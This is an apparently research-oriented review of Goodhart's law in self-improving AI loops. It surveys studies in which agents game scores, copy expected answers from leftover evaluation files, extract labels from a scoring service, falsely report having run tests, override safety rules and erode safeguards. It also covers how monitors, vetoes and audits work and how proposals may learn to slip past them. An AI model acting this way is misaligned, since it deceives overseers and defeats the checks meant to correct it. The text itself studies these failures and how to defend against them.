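In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which have different implications for the two arguments about strictness.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects on its errors. The winner's curse is an example. If the errors follow a bell curve, a higher threshold still raises the average true value of the selected items. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat because Bayesian statistics can correct for it, as Hu and Tang's pilot-based estimates do.

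In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary schedulers, higher throughput means a better program, but throughput five times the normal level means the program has skipped the work. The argument about gaming depends on this situation. *Embedded Agency* describes it as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the behaviour changes abruptly, so measurements on typical proposals give little warning.

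Causal Goodhart occurs when an action changes the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. In another task from the study by Oved and colleagues, the goal was to find a cheap plan for sending data between cloud regions. The simulator calculated the cost from network data that the submitted program supplied, so a program could report false data and reduce its calculated cost to a fraction of the true one. Whether strict selection favours such changes depends on the size of the false saving, and the figures for small and large exploits apply here too.

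Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent whose aims differ from those of the person who chose the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) described it as unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak. More recent agents have come closer. In early tests described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents searched their workspace, found files left from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers. An agent that looks for faults in the test can increase the number and size of exploits, so the rates in past proposals may poorly predict those in later ones.

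### When a higher threshold lowers the true result

The mathematics of Goodhart's law gives a more general condition for strictness to backfire. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measured score as

M = G + ξ,

where G is the true goal and ξ the error, and ask what happens to G among proposals with ever higher M. If G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves, the correlation between M and G in the selected group falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If very large errors are more common than very large true gains, as can happen when ξ follows a power law, the correlation among the top scores can turn negative. Selecting more strictly then lowers the true result.

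For such heavy-tailed errors, selecting a share of proposals smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between M and G over all proposals. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Keeping only the top 3% would require a correlation above 0.9995. These figures are rough and would be far too pessimistic for a score whose errors follow a bell curve.

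Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the goal and the error to depend on each other. When both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the goal rises without limit even as the score stops distinguishing between the top candidates, an outcome they call benign. In the weak form of the law, the goal stops short of its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum.

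Their example of the strong form combines a heavy-tailed error with a goal whose large values are much rarer. The largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest. For a high threshold m, the expected goal is approximately (η/m)^(b − 1), where η is the smallest possible error and b describes how quickly large errors become rare. If b is 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter. The transaction scheduler is similar, because a program can report a higher throughput by skipping more of the work.

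Researchers have not measured these distributions for most loops. A score with a fixed maximum, such as the share of tasks solved, limits how large errors can be, but exploits can still fill the top places if they reach 100% and other changes do not.

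## Evidence that safety-relevant behaviour changes over iterations

In most of the systems described below, safety-relevant behaviour got worse as the system improved itself. One coding agent refused 99% of requests for harmful code before it stored strategies from its own work, and 54% afterwards. The main exception is AIDE², a loop that rewrites an AI research agent, where gaming became less common. Several of the systems that got worse had no step for deciding which changes to keep, so they provide evidence about the changes language models propose but very little about selection.

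### Updates that pass no keep decision

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that train their own model, store memories, write tools or rearrange their workflow (the sequence of steps in which they call a model). Workflow changes were kept only if they raised a score, whereas new memories, tools and model weights took effect as soon as the agent produced them.

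In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked on SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and summarised strategies from its attempts. The researchers then tested it on RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt. They also used RedCode-Gen for the workflow experiment.

| What changed | Model | Requests refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
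| Strategies stored in memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% before, 54.4% after | 0.6% before, 20.6% after |
| Workflow optimised for a coding score | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% before, 5.6% after | 54.4% before, 83.1% after |

With the stored strategies, a quarter of the requests led to neither a refusal nor a successful attack, so the drop in refusals overstates the increase in harm. Because the comparison agent had no memory, the experiment cannot separate the effect of these particular strategies from the effect of putting any long text about solving coding tasks before a harmful request.

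When no keep rule filters the updates, a consistent decline must come from proposal bias or chance. The self-training results make chance unlikely. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding tasks and trains itself on its attempts to solve them. Shao and colleagues tested four models trained this way and a fifth trained on planning tasks by another method, and all five became less safe on the benchmarks they used. They also ran Absolute-Zero on two models for 200 steps, measured the share of safe answers every 10 steps, and found a clear downward trend. Safety can fall even when the data a model generates for itself contains nothing openly harmful. "Proposal bias" is a loose description here, because training adjusts a model's weights directly and never produces separate changes that a loop could reject.

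Memory can also change behaviour abruptly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, Shao and colleagues tested the agent on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. In the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and then began to associate refunds with high ratings. That customer appeared when they did by chance, but the ratings rewarded refunds at the company's expense, which resembles a correlated response. The evidence is thin because it comes from one simulated history and ten test queries.

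A larger test used 40 cases with histories written by the researchers. In one, past patients had given good ratings to a medical agent that offered reassurance, and the agent then suggested deep breathing to a patient who had been shot. Leading models chose the action with the best past ratings over the interests of users or the company in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the histories. The test shows that a misleading history can override a model's judgement, but it did not measure how often a loop would produce such a history by itself.

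In one tool experiment with eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of trials when they reused a tool they had written earlier. In another, six models refused at most 7.3% of software projects that contained hidden malicious code. Both experiments measured the level of risk rather than a change in it. Without matching figures for agents that solve every task from scratch, they cannot establish that repeated updating makes an agent less safe.

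### Paired agents that do not update

In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) criticise Shao and colleagues for comparing overall safety before and after updates without establishing what caused each failure. An agent might fail after an update by chance or for an unrelated reason. They also note that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safety training. The decline after self-training could therefore be a general effect of training.

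The benchmark compares each self-updating agent with a copy that never updates itself. Both act as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, finances, health records and other files. The updating agent first does ordinary tasks and may rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools along the way. The researchers then stop it from updating and give both agents the same safety tests. For example, an agent may have learned to combine records from several sources to complete a medical form. A later test checks whether it also reveals those records to an employer who does not need them.

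In 720 safety tests with three models, the updated agents failed 316 (43.9%), while the same agents without updates failed none. The updated agents also completed more of the tasks (47.2% compared with 35.7%). The agents without updates failed none because Das and colleagues started with tests those agents had passed, then revised them to find cases that only the updated agents failed. The 43.9% therefore does not estimate how often updates cause harm in ordinary use, and the researchers caution that the cases they found may not be representative.

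The results for every test version tried during the search are more informative. The updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%), and their twins failed 833 (24.3%). Only the updated agent failed in 514 cases, and only its twin failed in 242. The twins' failures confirm that a failure after an update is weak evidence that the update caused it.

Even the difference of 8 percentage points is probably an overestimate. The twin had to pass the first version of each test, so some tests entered the search because the twin had passed by luck, which is another form of the winner's curse. Later revisions aimed to make only the updated agent fail. The search also favoured ordinary tasks that led to updates relevant to the safety test, so a random sample of an agent's updates might have a smaller effect.

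No score-based rule decided which updates each agent kept, so these results again point to proposal bias. In many of the updates, the same change seems to have made the agent both more useful and less safe. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when the safe default would have been to always remove them. In others, a new instruction to "always" do something overrode an earlier safety rule. Updated tools led to failures in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory.

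If a loop selected such updates for task completion, the loss of safety would be a correlated response. To confirm this, researchers would have to compare two agents that differ only in one tool or instruction. Das and colleagues left this comparison to future work and compared agents with all their updates to agents with none.

A language model that did not know the outcomes labelled 480 traces of the agents' written reasoning, all from Kimi K2.5, one of the three models tested. By its labels, updated agents overrode a safety boundary in 39.2% of traces and left 46.6% of the risks in their reasoning unresolved, compared with 20.8% and 27.8% for their twins. At least some failures therefore began with an agent deciding to override a safeguard.

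### A workflow selected for its coding score

Shao and colleagues' workflow experiment did include selection. They used AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows, to improve an agent's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The search began with a single step that writes an answer and ran for 20 rounds, after which the researchers took the workflow with the best score. Its refusal rate on harmful requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%, although no part of the workflow looked dangerous.

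The chosen workflow writes three answers independently, then uses an ensemble step to pick one. This helps with programming problems because one of the three may be right when the others are wrong. It also gives a harmful request three chances to succeed. In one example, the ensemble step rejected a harmless program that only printed text and chose a fuller one that communicated with an attacker's server.

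A rough calculation suggests that this could account for the whole decline. If each answer had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the ensemble step always preferred an answer that was not a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three answers did:

0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of requests.

The measured figure was 5.6%. The close match with the formula's prediction may be partly luck, because a model tends to refuse the same requests each time, which would leave more refusals than predicted.

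A correlated response is the most plausible explanation, since the same feature can raise the coding score and reduce refusals. Hitchhiking is less likely, because the feature that appears to reduce refusals is the central part of the workflow, not an extra edit. But the result comes from one search with one model. A simple control would be to add the three answers and the ensemble step to the original workflow by hand, then measure the coding score and the refusals.

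### Gaming over a longer run

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints an earlier workshop paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which tracked gaming over 100 steps of code search. The workshop paper's main experiment used 43 tasks from KernelBench, in which an agent speeds up GPU kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics processor. The loop scored each kernel by its speed in isolation. Afterwards, the researchers used the kernel in training a complete AI model and measured the training speed. They counted a result as gaming if the kernel was faster in isolation but training failed or was no faster.

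By this definition, 73.8% of the kernel optimisations involved gaming. The figure was 46.8% for ten programming-contest tasks, where the loop selected programs using their scores on a few public test cases and the researchers rescored them on a larger private set. The study tested three models and several versions of the search, running each combination three times.

These percentages include results that few people would call cheating. On the contest tasks, gaming meant overfitting to the public cases. A real improvement to a kernel could also count as gaming. If the kernel takes up little of the training time, the improvement may make no visible difference, and measurement noise would then put the training speed at or below the starting level about half the time. The paper also gives examples of more serious exploits, such as turning off the calculation of gradients, which a model needs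 in order to learn.

On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with an apparent gain and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 points after 100. This could be because later gains were more likely to be false, or because the loop found apparent gains on more tasks while the same proportion of them was false. For instance, if two-thirds of apparent gains were false throughout, an increase in the share of tasks with an apparent gain from 40% to 87% would produce almost the same gaps.

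The loop changed only the kernels in these runs, not the agent's model. The study is therefore evidence about whether the selected programs can be trusted, not about whether the agent that writes them becomes more likely to cheat. The likely cause is a correlated response, in which changes that exploit the isolated speed test raise the score and can also make the kernel unsuitable for real use. Longer runs compare more candidates, so the growing gap fits the argument that stronger selection favours gaming, although later kernels could also inherit an exploit from earlier ones.

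Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe more deliberate gaming by research agents at Anthropic. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only the error-prone labels of a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

PGR = (strong model's result with the method − weak model's result) / (strong model's result with correct labels − weak model's result).

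After 800 combined hours, the agents scored 0.97 on data about which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had scored 0.23 by tuning existing methods for seven days.

The agents also raised the score in ways the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could label answers without using either model as intended. On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They also tried many random seeds, kept the model that scored best by chance and used it to train the next one.

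The agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring service. Each test item had two possible labels, so an agent could change only one prediction and see whether the score rose. The agents did this for the five items they were least certain about. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new exploits.

Wen and colleagues show that capable agents propose exploits without being told to, and that a loop selecting on the score would keep many of them. Similarly, some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs falsely reported that they had run tests. Wen and colleagues do not count how often each exploit occurred or compare early attempts with late ones, so their study is not evidence that gaming increased over time.

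### A loop in which gaming declined

AIDE² is the clearest case of improvement in a property outside the score. Srikanth and colleagues built it from two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent writes and improves code for a fixed set of tasks, guided by public scores. The outer loop rewrites the agent's own code. It grades each new version by the average private score of the solutions that the agent submits,

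g(a) = (1/T) × Σ r_t,

where T is the number of tasks and r_t the private score on task t. The agent never sees the private scores while it works. A new version replaces the incumbent only if its grade is higher, and every version has the same budget for each task.

In the main run, the outer loop made 99 proposals and kept seven (7%). The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The researchers measured gaming on GPU kernels, a type of task not used in selection. They inserted the kernels into three kinds of model training, giving 38 pairs of kernel and training program. They counted gaming if a kernel ran more than 2% faster in isolation but, in training, crashed or lost over half of that gain.

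The starting agent gamed 55% of the combinations, the step 47 version gamed 39%, and the final version gamed 32%. The engineers' agent gamed 39%. These rates can't be compared with the 73.8% in the workshop paper because the definitions and tasks differ.

The decline from 21 to 12 of the 38 combinations is progress on this measure only if it is not due to chance or to the agent finding fewer speed-ups. If the combinations were independent, the difference of 24 percentage points would be slightly more than twice its standard error. The evidence is probably weaker than that, since the same kernel can appear with more than one training program. Finding fewer speed-ups would also lower the rate, because a kernel counts as gaming only if it runs faster in isolation. An agent that got better on four other benchmarks seems unlikely to have found fewer, but the share of apparent speed-ups that were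 false would be a clearer measure.

Selection on the private score is one plausible cause of the decline in gaming. An agent gains nothing from exploiting the public score if its solution fails on private data. In three runs of AIDE², about a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so a loop selecting on public scores would have favoured them. If this explanation is right, the decline in gaming was a beneficial correlated response. It would also mean that the selection score partly covered gaming, since the private grade penalised something similar.

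The final agent's code suggests a more direct cause. Every prompt for writing code includes a reminder that hidden data will determine the score and a request for robust solutions. This line may have raised the agent's grade, or it may have been kept because it came with a more useful change. Another safeguard, meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that scored well by luck, made no difference on the benchmarks. When the runs were replayed, it never changed the agent's choice.

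Srikanth and colleagues cannot tell which of the seven changes reduced gaming. Removing the reminder from the final agent and measuring gaming and the grade again would help distinguish hitchhiking from a correlated response. The reduction could also be due to chance, because the gaming figures come from a single lineage.

AIDE² is weaker evidence for a strict threshold than its rejection rate suggests. It kept any change that improved the grade, with no extra margin, and some of the 92 proposals it did not keep had failed to run. The seven kept changes raised the grade by an average of 0.011, but the researchers regard differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with ordinary variation between runs, so one or more of the seven may have improved the grade only by chance. The score, which measured results the agent could not see, is what distinguishes AIDE² from the loops with more gaming.

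### Varying the strength of selection

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) varies selection strength directly, but in a mathematical model, not in real AI systems. Each simulated AI model has a fixed number of "beliefs". A belief has a signal, which affects the result of an alignment test, and a value, which represents its real effect on the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative. Beliefs act independently, their values stay fixed, and a model's test score F is an average of the signals of the beliefs that the test questions activate.

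The probability that model i becomes a parent of a model in the next generation is proportional to

e^(βF_i),

so β sets the strength of selection. If one model scores 0.1 higher than another, it is 11% more likely to reproduce at β = 1 and about 4.5 times as likely at β = 15.

In the first simulations, signals and values follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ, and models pass on their beliefs unchanged. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

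1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / (2π),

which is 25% when signal and value are unrelated and 10% when ρ is 0.8. Changing β had little effect on the outcome, with deceptive beliefs making up between 19.0% and 21.4% at the end for every setting. Changing ρ had a large effect. The final share fell from 34.7% at ρ = 0 to zero at ρ = 1. Stronger selection mainly brought the population to its final state sooner. Without new beliefs, selection can only choose among the models present at the start.

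Mutation makes the simulation more like a self-improvement loop because it keeps supplying changes. Eicher added it to a version with beneficial, neutral and deceptive groups of beliefs. At β = 15, the final test score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without. The average true value with mutation was −0.058 at β = 1 and −0.083 at β = 15, so making selection much stronger did not improve it.

Eicher interprets the small drop in true value as a harmful effect of stronger selection, but it may be noise. Each setting had 50 runs. If their results varied as much as in a similar simulation without mutation, the drop is about equal to its standard error. The lack of any improvement follows from the assumption that beneficial and deceptive beliefs have the same average signal, which means that selecting on test scores cannot separate the two groups. The simulation therefore illustrates the formula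 for a correlated response, in which the relationship between score and value matters more than the strictness of selection. It cannot establish what that relationship is in a real loop.

None of the experiments on real systems described here varies only the strictness of the keep rule and then measures honesty, refusals or gaming. Wen and colleagues' limits on submissions are a partial test, because they reduce the number of candidates an agent can compare. The limits suppressed gaming only when extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same exploits. This is unsurprising for label extraction, because an agent that already has one score can learn five labels with only five more submissions. Wen and colleagues do not report gaming rates for each limit, so it is unclear whether moderate limits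 reduced gaming at all.

SpecBench compares three search rules on the same 30 programming tasks, which range from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately, while held-out tests check whether the features work together. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, and a held-out test would require both in one query. Zhao and colleagues measure gaming as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out ones.

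The rules differ in how they use the visible score:

| Search rule | What it does with a new version |
|---|---|
| Linear | always continues from it, and returns the last version |
| Autoresearch | follows a single chain, and keeps the version with the best visible score |
| AIDE | stores versions in a tree, and usually builds on the one with the best visible score |

The gap was not consistently smallest under Linear, although it should have been if selection on the visible score were the main cause of gaming. With Claude Code as the coding agent, the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points under all three rules. It was largest under Autoresearch with Codex and under AIDE with OpenCode. In longer searches, the typical gap grew under AIDE and Linear but was flatter under Autoresearch.

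The gap's growth under Linear is the most useful result for separating the causes, because Linear accepts every version and its outer loop therefore acts as a control without selection. Growth there must come largely from the changes the coding agent proposes. This is a form of proposal bias, since the agent sees the visible tests and writes code to pass them. The control is imperfect because the agent can run the tests and discard its own failed attempts before it submits a version.

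The comparison has two other weaknesses as a test of strictness. First, almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, so the rules had little difference in score to select on. Second, the gap includes ordinary failures as well as dishonesty. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the tests, but many other gaps arose because features that worked separately failed when combined. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if part of the gap reflects a lack of skill.

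## Checking properties that the score does not measure

People who run a loop can bring an unselected property, such as safety, under selection in three ways. With a veto, the loop tests the property on every change it is about to keep and rejects the change if the property gets worse. A score term adds the property to the selection score with some weight, so a large gain in performance can outweigh a loss of safety. In a periodic audit, someone compares the current version with the starting version and rolls back to an earlier one if the property has declined too far. The audit does not affect the loop's decisions about which changes to keep.

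*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a veto on any new capability that fails machine-checkable tests the developers fixed in advance. The developers also recheck the safety rules from earlier stages. *SAHOO* (2026) halts the whole loop when a round violates several critical constraints.

### The cost in rejected improvements

How many useful and harmful changes a veto rejects depends on how it treats uncertain results. Suppose 2% of a parent agent's answers are unsafe, and the loop runs 100 independent safety tests on the parent and 100 on each child. If the loop rejects every child with more unsafe answers than its parent, it rejects about 40% of the improvements that don't affect safety and just under 60% of the changes that raise the unsafe share to 3%. If it rejects only statistically significant rises, it loses almost no improvements but lets through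 more than 90% of those harmful changes.

A veto can also raise the score. *SAGE* (2026) adds a safeguard against losses that an average score does not show, such as when a change fixes ten tasks but permanently breaks five others. The safeguard lowered the rate of these regressions in 19 of 20 settings and gave the highest final score in all 20. These regressions were losses in task performance, so preventing them helped the score directly, which a veto on dishonesty might not do.

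A score term can be cheap if the property and the score conflict only weakly. Let x be a change's effect on the score and y its effect on honesty, each with a standard deviation of one unit, and let r be their correlation. If the loop selects on x + w·y, the average effect of a kept change on honesty is proportional to r + w, so the weight w = −r stops the average decline. For the same share of proposals kept, the gain in x shrinks by a factor of

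√(1 − r²).

With r = −0.1, as in the earlier illustration with 1,000 proposals, the loop loses 0.5% of its gain. With r = −0.5, it loses 13%. Noisy safety tests increase the loss. If the noise in measured honesty has 16 times the variance of the true effects, the loop loses about 8% of its gain at r = −0.1.

The weight on honesty keeps it steady only on average, so honesty can still drift. At w = 0.1, a change that gains one unit of score also passes even if it loses five units of honesty. A veto based on an accurate honesty test would reject such a change.

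An audit does not reject individual improvements, but a rollback discards every helpful change made since the version it restores. When audits are more frequent, each rollback discards fewer helpful changes, but the audits use up more test data.

### How many tests each comparison needs

To detect a rise in the share of unsafe answers from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each version needs about

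n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent tests.

| Comparison | Unsafe share | Tests per version |
|---|---|---|
| First kept change with its parent | 2% → 3% | 3,800 |
| Tenth kept change with its parent | 11% → 12% | 16,000 |
| Version after ten changes with the start | 2% → 12% | 100 |
| A rare failure that becomes ten times as common | 0.001% → 0.01% | 107,000 |

A veto with 100 tests per version would probably miss every one of the ten one-point steps. Each child that passes becomes the parent in the next comparison, so the baseline gets worse along with the agent. The audit's baseline is the starting version, which doesn't change, so the ten small losses add up to a difference that 100 tests can detect. But the audit may detect it late. After five steps, when the share is 7%, 100 tests have only about a 40% chance of revealing the rise.

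The starting version is also a better baseline than the best version so far, which *SAHOO* uses to define a regression in quality. Because of the winner's curse, the highest score among 100 equally good versions would exceed their true level by about 2.5 standard errors, so a stable loop would seem to have declined when compared with it.

Running the parent and child on the same prompts can reduce the number of tests needed. If the child failed every test that its parent failed, plus another 1% of the tests, about 800 paired tests would be enough to detect the rise in failure rate from 2% to 3%.

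Both the veto and the audit miss rare, severe failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 1% chance of appearing in 100 tests and a 32% chance of appearing in 3,800. Even if it appears in none of the 3,800 tests, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,300. Testers can improve the odds of seeing a failure by constructing situations that provoke it, but only if they think of those situations.

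### Safeguards that back each other up

A check can also fail because the harm has not happened yet. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied agents whose instructions contain several overlapping safeguards. In one environment, an agent's notes hold login details for various apps, and some tasks include another user's working login as a trap. One safeguard names the owner of each note, and another tells the agent to use a login only if it belongs to the person who made the request. With the main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either safeguard alone was enough to prevent misuse.

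Deleting one safeguard while another still works has almost no effect that a test can detect. Such deletions caused new harm in 1.6% of trap tasks, so a batch with four traps would reveal the problem in about 6% of decisions. One loop used a veto that checked every trap task in its batches, but the loop still accepted three deletions in a row. The final agent misused logins in 2.5% of runs, compared with none at the start. Given the same instructions, a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, misused logins in 57.5% of runs.

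An audit against the start would have compared 2.5% with zero and probably found no problem. Das and colleagues' paired agents, described earlier, would also miss the loss, because both agents in a pair run on the same model. To find the loss, an auditor has to remove the remaining safeguards one at a time or test the instructions with another model.

In most of the 411 loops, every proposal was a deletion that the researchers had planted. The results therefore show what a keep rule lets through, but give little evidence of how often a language model would propose such a deletion. In the 18 loops where a model could edit freely, it rarely deleted a safeguard outright and instead rewrote the checks inside it. When tested alone, the rewritten safeguards let through 19 percentage points more harm than the originals.

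The same experiments tested stronger selection, using a significance test on task success. When safeguards did not lower the agent's task success, the test stopped most deletions of them, because a deletion could pass only by luck. It did this by rejecting almost all edits. It accepted 8% of edits that truly raised success by 7.5 points, while the keep-if-better rule accepted 96%.

When a safeguard lowered task success, a more accurate score sped up the safeguard's loss. In a simulated operations service, one safeguard required the agent to ask an owner before deleting data, and the researchers set it to lower task success by 15 points. With 20 tasks per batch, all six agents kept the safeguard after the significance test. With 40 tasks, all six lost it, because the larger batch allowed the test to detect that removing the safeguard raised the score. This loss is a correlated response to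 selection for task success.

Two rules preserved the overlap between safeguards. One makes the safety text read-only. The other tests each change by removing each remaining safeguard in turn and running the agent 30 times without it, and rejects the change unless the agent stays safe in every run. Keeping the wording of the safety text may not be enough. In three runs of the prompt optimizer GEPA, every safety rule survived word for word, but two of the three final agents misused logins when run with a weaker model.

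### A 64-item audit set

Hu and Tang tested how well a small audit corrects a loop's own report of its progress. They scored each loop's starting instruction and its instruction after 19 rounds on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. In loops with 16 selection items, the self-reported gain was 10.8 points too high on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. The audit removed the average bias and cut the root-mean-square error to 5.7 points. It took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget for testing candidates.

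An error of 5.7 points is still almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points. In loops with 256 selection items, the audit had a larger typical error (6.7 points) than the self-report (4.7 points). The self-report had little bias left to remove and used four times as many items as the audit.

These figures concern accuracy on classification and mathematics tasks. Safety tests should also be unbiased if they use fresh items, but they are too imprecise for rare failures. If 2% of answers are unsafe, 64 tests will produce no unsafe answers 27% of the time. The measured difference between two such versions has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is larger than the unsafe share. The audit would detect a rise from 2% to 12% about 60% of the time.

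Hu and Tang graded answers by fixed rules, but deciding whether an answer is dishonest often takes a human or a language model. Testing on new items does not correct that judge's mistakes. They also drew their audit items from the same pool as the selection items, so the audit items were a fair sample of the task. There is no comparable pool of situations in which an agent might do serious harm.

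### When audit results steer the loop

An audit loses its value as its results begin to influence which version survives. Suppose ten versions each give unsafe answers 5% of the time, and a team runs 100 tests on each and releases the one with the fewest failures. If the failures are independent, the released version will have failed about 2% of its tests, even though its true rate is still 5%. Rollbacks have a similar effect, even with fresh tests. If an audit catches a bad version 80% of the time, and the loop produces another equally bad one after every rollback, there is a 67% chance that one of the first five will pass.

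*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) used random data to demonstrate the problem. The data had 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no method could predict a label with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, used the held-out data to confirm them, and built a classifier from 500 of them. The classifier then scored over 63% on the same held-out data. The analyst had used those data only to check the attributes, but keeping the attributes that passed fitted the classifier to random patterns in the held-out data.

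Their remedy, called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from each check:

1. It compares a result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that they agree.
3. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out result with added noise and uses up one unit of a fixed budget.
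4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy, but its formal guarantee requires far more data than any safety audit would have. By the paper's formula, 100 checks with a budget of ten disagreements and a tolerance of 5 points need about 55 million held-out items. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in the experiment, where 10,000 items were enough. Thresholdout also needs two measurements of the same property, so a loop that never measures honesty would need two sets of honesty tests, one for everyday use and one for Thresholdout to protect.

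*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler approach called SIREN, which begins after the search has ended and the list of candidate versions is final. It repeatedly splits a separate pool of items in two, uses one half to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and averages the results. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and law, the winner's score on the same items used to pick it was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

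Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. With the settings used, SIREN gives nearly equal weight to every candidate on the list, so its reference value is close to the list's average, and the best candidate may be better than that. More importantly for a loop, SIREN's guarantees hold only if the search is over. If the loop resumes searching after a bad result, the next report needs new items. A team that wants audits to trigger rollbacks should therefore reserve a separate set of tests for the final report.

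### Mitigations tested in self-updating agents

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for the declines they had measured. All of them helped, but none restored the original level of safety.

| Remedy | Measure | Before self-updating | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training after self-training | safe answers | above 62.8% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Telling the agent that memories are "for reference only" | harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
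| The same instruction, with misleading memories | unsafe choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Safety instruction in the step that picks an answer | harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Asking agents to judge whether outside software was safe before turning it into a tool had a larger effect. Qwen3-235B then refused 69% of the projects with hidden malicious code, up from 7%, but still accepted almost a third. Shao and colleagues also propose scanning each new tool for vulnerabilities before the agent stores it. This would be a true veto, but they did not test it.

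Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and blocks answers that seem likely to cause harm. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs (71%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (10%). It caught about 90% of the harm from updated instructions and memory but only 55% from updated tools, because a faulty tool can do damage while the reasoning looks harmless. In the test data, 41% of outputs were harmful. If only 2% were harmful in ordinary use, about seven out of eight alarms would be false. The monitor blocks outputs but does not affect which updates are kept, so the harmful update stays in the lineage.

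*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) compares two ways to keep a model refusing harmful requests while a loop trains its weights. The first added a reward for safe answers to the score. This reduced both the loss of refusals and the gain in capability. The second constrained the model's internals. The researchers located the internal features that contribute to refusals, less than 2% of the total. Switching these features off cut one model's refusals from 96% to 49%. Training then penalised any change in them. Refusals stayed above 95%, and capability rose about as much as in unrestricted training.

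The constraint makes the model less useful, as the researchers report keeping refusals of harmless requests only "below 18%". It is also unclear how strong the constraint was, because the paper gives the penalty's weight as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. At 0.5, refusals of harmful requests reached only about 90%. The constraint protects refusal because the researchers knew which features to protect. Nobody has shown that the method works for honesty, and it does not apply to loops that edit only code or instructions.

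### Whether a veto selects for changes that pass it

The main objection to a veto is that it is also a form of selection. It removes the harmful changes its tests can detect, so the harmful changes that remain are mostly ones the tests cannot detect.

A veto can raise the share of the remaining harmful changes that the tests cannot detect, while still reducing the total number of harmful changes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 score-raising proposals are harmful, that the tests can in principle detect half of these, and that the veto catches 80% of that half. This leaves 60 harmful changes, 40% fewer than before, but 50 of them (83%) are undetectable, compared with half before. If the loop continues until it has kept 1,000 changes, it ends up with about 62 harmful ones, of which 52 are undetectable. That is about two more undetectable changes than without the veto, and about 40 fewer detectable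 ones.

The objection is stronger if the proposals respond to the veto. A language model that sees which changes failed, and why, may learn to write changes that pass without being any safer. The share of proposals with harm that the veto cannot detect would then rise during the run. Hiding the veto's results from the model reduces this effect, and auditing with different tests can measure what the veto missed. Read-only safety text, which So and colleagues tested, avoids part of the problem by preventing some changes.

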